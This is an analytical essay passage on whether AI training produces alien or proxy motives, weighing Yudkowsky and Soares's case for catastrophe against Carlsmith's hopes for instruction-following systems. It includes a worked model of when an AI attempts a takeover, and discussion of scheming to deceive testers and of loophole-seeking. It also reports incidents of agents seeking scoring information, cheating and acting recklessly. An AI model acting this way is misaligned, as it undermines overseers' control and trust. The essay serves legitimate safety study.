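The case for the first step relies heavily on evolution. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the book's website, gives the example of squirrels. Those that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter and breed. In principle, a squirrel could hide nuts as part of a plan to have offspring, but it would need a brain that understood winter, food and mating. A simple urge to hide nuts was much easier for evolution to produce. People crave sugar for a similar reason. Sweetness was a good guide to nutrition for our ancestors, but now that we can make junk food, the tastiest foods are bad for us.

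On this view, training likewise strengthens whatever most easily improves a system's scores, which may not be what its developers wanted. For example, a chatbot that tries to help the user often gets the same human ratings as one that tries to make the user say it helped. Training can then give a chatbot something like an urge to flatter people, which becomes dangerous when a user is at risk of psychosis.

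The second step assumes that the system has many such drives. Yudkowsky and Soares think at least one of them will probably be impossible to satisfy fully, so the system could always do slightly better by using more matter and energy. In their view, human extinction would be a side effect and wouldn't require the system to hate people.

Carlsmith sees this as a new version of an older argument that human value is *fragile*. If a system's values leave out just one thing we care about, such as variety, and it optimises hard enough, it might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. But in a comment Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the book doesn't rely much on such near misses, because current methods are too poor to get that close. He expects a system to learn some of our values roughly correctly on its training examples, but to rank highest an outcome very different from anything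 its developers hoped for.

### Why following instructions may be more forgiving

Carlsmith agrees that a system that will pursue long-term goals without limit or correction must have almost exactly the right values, and that current methods can't achieve that. Yudkowsky calls such a system a *sovereign*. Carlsmith points out that even a sovereign with perfect values would probably take over, since control would help it bring about good outcomes.

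He would rather build systems that follow instructions and never "go rogue", for instance by resisting shutdown or seizing power. This requires motives that apply to actions more than to outcomes. An honest person, in this sense, refuses to tell a lie now even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. Similarly, a system could check whether each possible action follows its instructions and reject those that don't. It could still work towards a long-term outcome if told to.

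Carlsmith's intuition is that a concept doesn't need to be as accurate when a system uses it to reject actions as when the system tries to maximise it. He compares recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs with creating the most cat-like image possible. A system with a slightly odd concept of "cat" might do well at the first task but produce something bizarre at the second.

He also imagines a system that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If honesty would have stopped the system from going rogue, schmonesty might too. Similarly, two friends may disagree about whether some far-fetched hypothetical act is dishonest, and we could still trust both of them in an unusual situation.

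On this account, strange motives lead to disaster only if they make a system seek power when it has a real chance to go rogue. A system that produced nonsense in that situation would be useless but not catastrophic. Carlsmith argues that the book shows at most that a system's behaviour will be imperfect somewhere. He knows of no argument that slightly wrong motives for following instructions would lead to catastrophe in the way that slightly wrong values in a sovereign are argued to.

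He also disputes that a little ambition is enough for a system to attempt a takeover. He separates four parts of its motives: *ambition* (how much it wants power), *inhibition* (how much it dislikes going rogue), *failure aversion* (how much it fears a failed attempt), and *satisfaction* (how content it is with its best legitimate option).

Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 10 and a failed one at −5. Its dislike of going rogue subtracts 4 from either outcome, and its best legitimate option is worth 1. If p is its chance of success, an attempt is worth 10p − 5(1 − p) − 4.

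| Chance of success | Value of an attempt | Does it try? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −7.5 | No |
| 50% | −1.5 | No |
| 70% | 1.5 | Yes |
| 100% | 6 | Yes |

The same motives are safe when the system's chance of success is below two-thirds and unsafe when it is higher. If success were certain, fear of failure would no longer matter, and the system's inhibition would have to be at least 9 instead of 4. This is why Carlsmith is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with systems that could easily take over.

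### How far the classifier comparison goes

Image classifiers are Carlsmith's main example of something that can be alien and still reliable. They make mistakes no person would make, but they usually recognise a cat in a new photograph. His point gets some support from the networks that matched human performance on distorted photographs, apparently by using different strategies than people do.

But an image classifier doesn't choose which photographs it is given. At a talk Carlsmith gave in December 2025, a questioner pointed out that more capable AI systems may search through many more possible plans, and that search tends to find the strange cases where a learned rule fails. Attackers use search in the same way to find small changes to an image that fool a classifier.

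Suppose a system's rule against harmful plans wrongly allows one in 10,000 of them, and that these mistakes are independent. If the system happens to consider 100 harmful plans, there is about a 1% chance that the rule will allow at least one. If the system searches 50,000 harmful plans for any that the rule allows, the chance is over 99%, even though the rule is just as accurate.

Carlsmith replied that the system needn't be searching for ways around its rule. An honest person just doesn't consider lying. They don't look for the most honest possible action, or for the most profitable statement that technically isn't a lie. But he conceded that a system pursuing a long-term goal does have a reason to look for loopholes. If a rule blocks one route to the goal, the system may find a similar route that the rule doesn't cover. Alignment researchers call this the *nearest unblocked neighbour*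 problem.

Human-like concepts could make mistakes rarer, but they wouldn't solve this problem, since people often find loopholes in their own rules. If a more human-like rule approved only one harmful plan in a million, a search through 50,000 harmful plans would find a loophole about 5% of the time. A search through five million would find one almost every time. The real numbers are unknown, but researchers could test how quickly a system's refusals start to fail as it searches more plans, and whether this happens more slowly in systems with more human-like concepts.

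The comparison also assumes that the system isn't deceiving its testers. An AI system that wanted power might behave well to win people's trust and then misbehave later, which a cat classifier wouldn't do. Carlsmith calls this *scheming* and thinks strange drives are one way it could arise. He would need to rule it out by other means before relying on a system's good behaviour in tests.

Another concern is how much changes between testing and use. The book's website, as Carlsmith quotes it, says that a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations "radically unlike its training environment", because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith answers that developers can try to change one thing at a time, by testing a system thoroughly at a fixed level of ability and only then giving it more freedom. He compares this to getting to know someone well before giving them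 an important job, and not handing them a mind-altering drug on their first day.

A questioner doubted that developers would have the time. In the questioner's example, a company's AI researchers invent a new and much better kind of AI, but a rival has stolen the company's current model, so the company has only two months to put a million copies of the new system in charge of its research. Carlsmith agreed that a fundamentally new kind of system would be a good reason to worry that earlier safety work no longer applied. This seems to seriously limit his argument, since competition could force developers to make the large jumps he wants them to avoid.

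Other critics doubt that a capable system would keep rules of this kind. Gillen argues in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* that competence pushes a system towards stable long-term goals. Someone who ignored free money every Tuesday, because they didn't care about money on Tuesdays, would regret it on Wednesday and try to change. A system whose goals depended too much on the moment might do the same. This pressure is plausible, but a rule against lying isn't much like indifference to money on Tuesdays, because a person can be honest every day without often undermining their other goals. Carlsmith thinks that how much a system loses by following such rules matters more than whether the rules fit perfectly consistent preferences.

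A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that because developers mostly reward results, a system's planning will aim at results and its rules may remain superficial. The reader would make keeping people in control the system's main goal, so that it had no reason to look for a way around that control. The reader also hopes that a system with roughly this goal would want to correct its remaining errors. But the system would then be optimising for its own concept of "people in control", which brings back the problem of getting a concept right under heavy optimisation.

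Carlsmith accepts that alien motives make it harder to predict how a system will behave in a new situation, and he thinks a system that could destroy the world needs to be far more reliable than an image classifier. He calls relying on smarter-than-human systems with strange drives "extremely dangerous", though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work. He wants earlier, more manageable systems to help people find an alternative.

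### Motives behind the failures so far

If training tends to produce alien drives, we might expect signs of them when AI systems misbehave. In his November 2025 essay, Carlsmith wrote that most of the bad behaviour so far had served goals that people could recognise, such as being helpful, finishing a task, playing a character or surviving. He knew of no system that had concluded it was alien to people and should take over for that reason. Some chains of thought did strike him as creepy, including one in which a model deciding whether to cheat kept repeating odd phrases about "illusions" and "marinade". However, odd wording is only weak evidence that a model has alien goals.

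He also complains that pessimists treat bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. An example with invented numbers shows how much each should count. Suppose a system with human-like motives would behave well in 95% of new situations, and one with alien motives in 90%. Suppose also that we at first think the two are equally likely. One bad incident raises the probability of alien motives to 67%. One good result lowers it only to 49%, so it takes about 13 good results to cancel one bad incident.

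The pessimists are therefore right to pay more attention to a bad incident than to a good result, but they would be wrong to ignore a long run of good results. An important exception, which another reader of the essay pointed out, is a system that cares only about reward. It would behave well for as long as people could control it, so we would learn very little from its good behaviour under those conditions.

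Two investigations in 2026 looked at much more serious incidents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that nearly all of 100 sampled OpenAI agents wanted information about how an evaluation was scoring them, and some also wanted to help other agents. In September, Anthropic concluded that its own models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly in pursuit of their assigned tasks. It found no evidence of goals beyond those tasks.

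None of these motives is hard to understand. Students also want to know how an exam will be marked, and people make excuses for reckless behaviour when they badly want to succeed. So the investigations are some evidence against the idea that alien goals already cause the worst failures.

The incidents better fit another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which is that training can instil a proxy for the intended goal. Wanting a good score is a proxy for wanting to do the task as people intended, much as a taste for sugar was a proxy for good nutrition. A proxy can be easy to understand and still lead a system to do things its developers would never have approved. The incidents are therefore better evidence that training produces the wrong motives than that it produces alien ones.

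The evidence about motives also has limits. Investigators rely partly on what models write about their own reasoning, and models may describe their motives in familiar words because they learned to write from people. A drive with no ordinary name could then look like ambition or a desire to help. These systems were also trying to complete particular tasks, while the book predicts what a far more capable system would do if nobody could stop it.

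In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that machine intelligence comes from a process so different from the one behind human intelligence that we can't assume it will follow human principles, or extend them to new situations as people would. He describes two main ways to train a model to behave well. Developers can reward good behaviour directly, but this works less reliably in situations the training didn't cover. They can also build on the human values a model absorbed from text, but later training on very hard goals can teach the model to bend those values to justify whatever it needs to do.

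That second weakness is a problem for anyone who hopes that human concepts will keep a model safe. A model could keep an ordinary concept of honesty or harm and still learn to rationalise acting against it. People do this too, so a model's behaviour could get worse without its concepts becoming less human-like.

### The dangers of a human-like mind

If AI systems think much as people do, some of our reasons for trusting or distrusting people will apply to them. People can be kind and honest, but they also lie, seek power and make excuses. Language models have learned from descriptions of all these behaviours, and the models that became broadly malicious after training on insecure code seem to have drawn on what they had learned about villains.

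Carlsmith thinks an AI system's situation could make this worse. Developers monitor the system, change its values and can switch it off at any time. Most people would resist such treatment, and it would usually be wrong to treat a person this way. A system that had learned to respond like a human might resist too, and the more human-like it was, the less we could expect it to accept these safety measures.

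People are still of some use as a model for safe AI. Most of them obey the law and cooperate, even though they wouldn't let others kill or brainwash them. Carlsmith suggests that an AI system could act like a conscientious objector, refusing to take part in something terrible without trying to stop people from retraining it or shutting it down. He also thinks it may not be very hard to build a system that behaves more ethically than many people in everyday situations. Building one that anyone should trust with unlimited power would be much harder, but he wouldn't trust a human with that power either.

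A human-like mind doesn't guarantee good motives. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* points out that people only sometimes end up with good social motives, and that nobody knows how to program such motives into an AI system. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks why an AI system wouldn't absorb moral rules as most children do. One possible reason is that evolution prepared children to take rewards and punishments as moral lessons, while a system without that preparation might learn only to comply on the surface. Yudkowsky answers that several things would go wrong at once, and he doesn't think we would be saved if a few of them went as they do in children.

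Some alignment researchers see a dilemma. If an AI system reaches human-level ability by working internally much as people do, developers could quickly improve on the human design, and AI progress could become too fast to manage. They could, for instance, copy one person's most productive habits of thought into ten thousand minds. If the system works very differently, people would lose their most natural way of understanding it. We can usually make sense of someone's trip to the shop because shops, money and coffee cups mean much the same to them as to us. With an alien mind, we might have to rely on patterns in its past behaviour, which might not hold when its situation changed.

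The first half of the dilemma doesn't depend much on human-likeness. Anyone can copy software, whether or not it thinks as we do, and companies already run thousands of copies of the same model. A very different kind of mind could also improve quickly, which would combine both problems. Rapid progress would be especially bad for Carlsmith's approach, because he wants developers to test each system before moving on to a more capable one.

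The second half is more relevant to alignment, but there may be a way around it. People often deal with others whose thinking they don't understand by agreeing on rules for what each may do, as in a contract. An AI system might follow such rules for reasons no person shares. Its developers would then have to find out how reliably it followed the rules, and they couldn't assume it would understand an unfamiliar case as they did.
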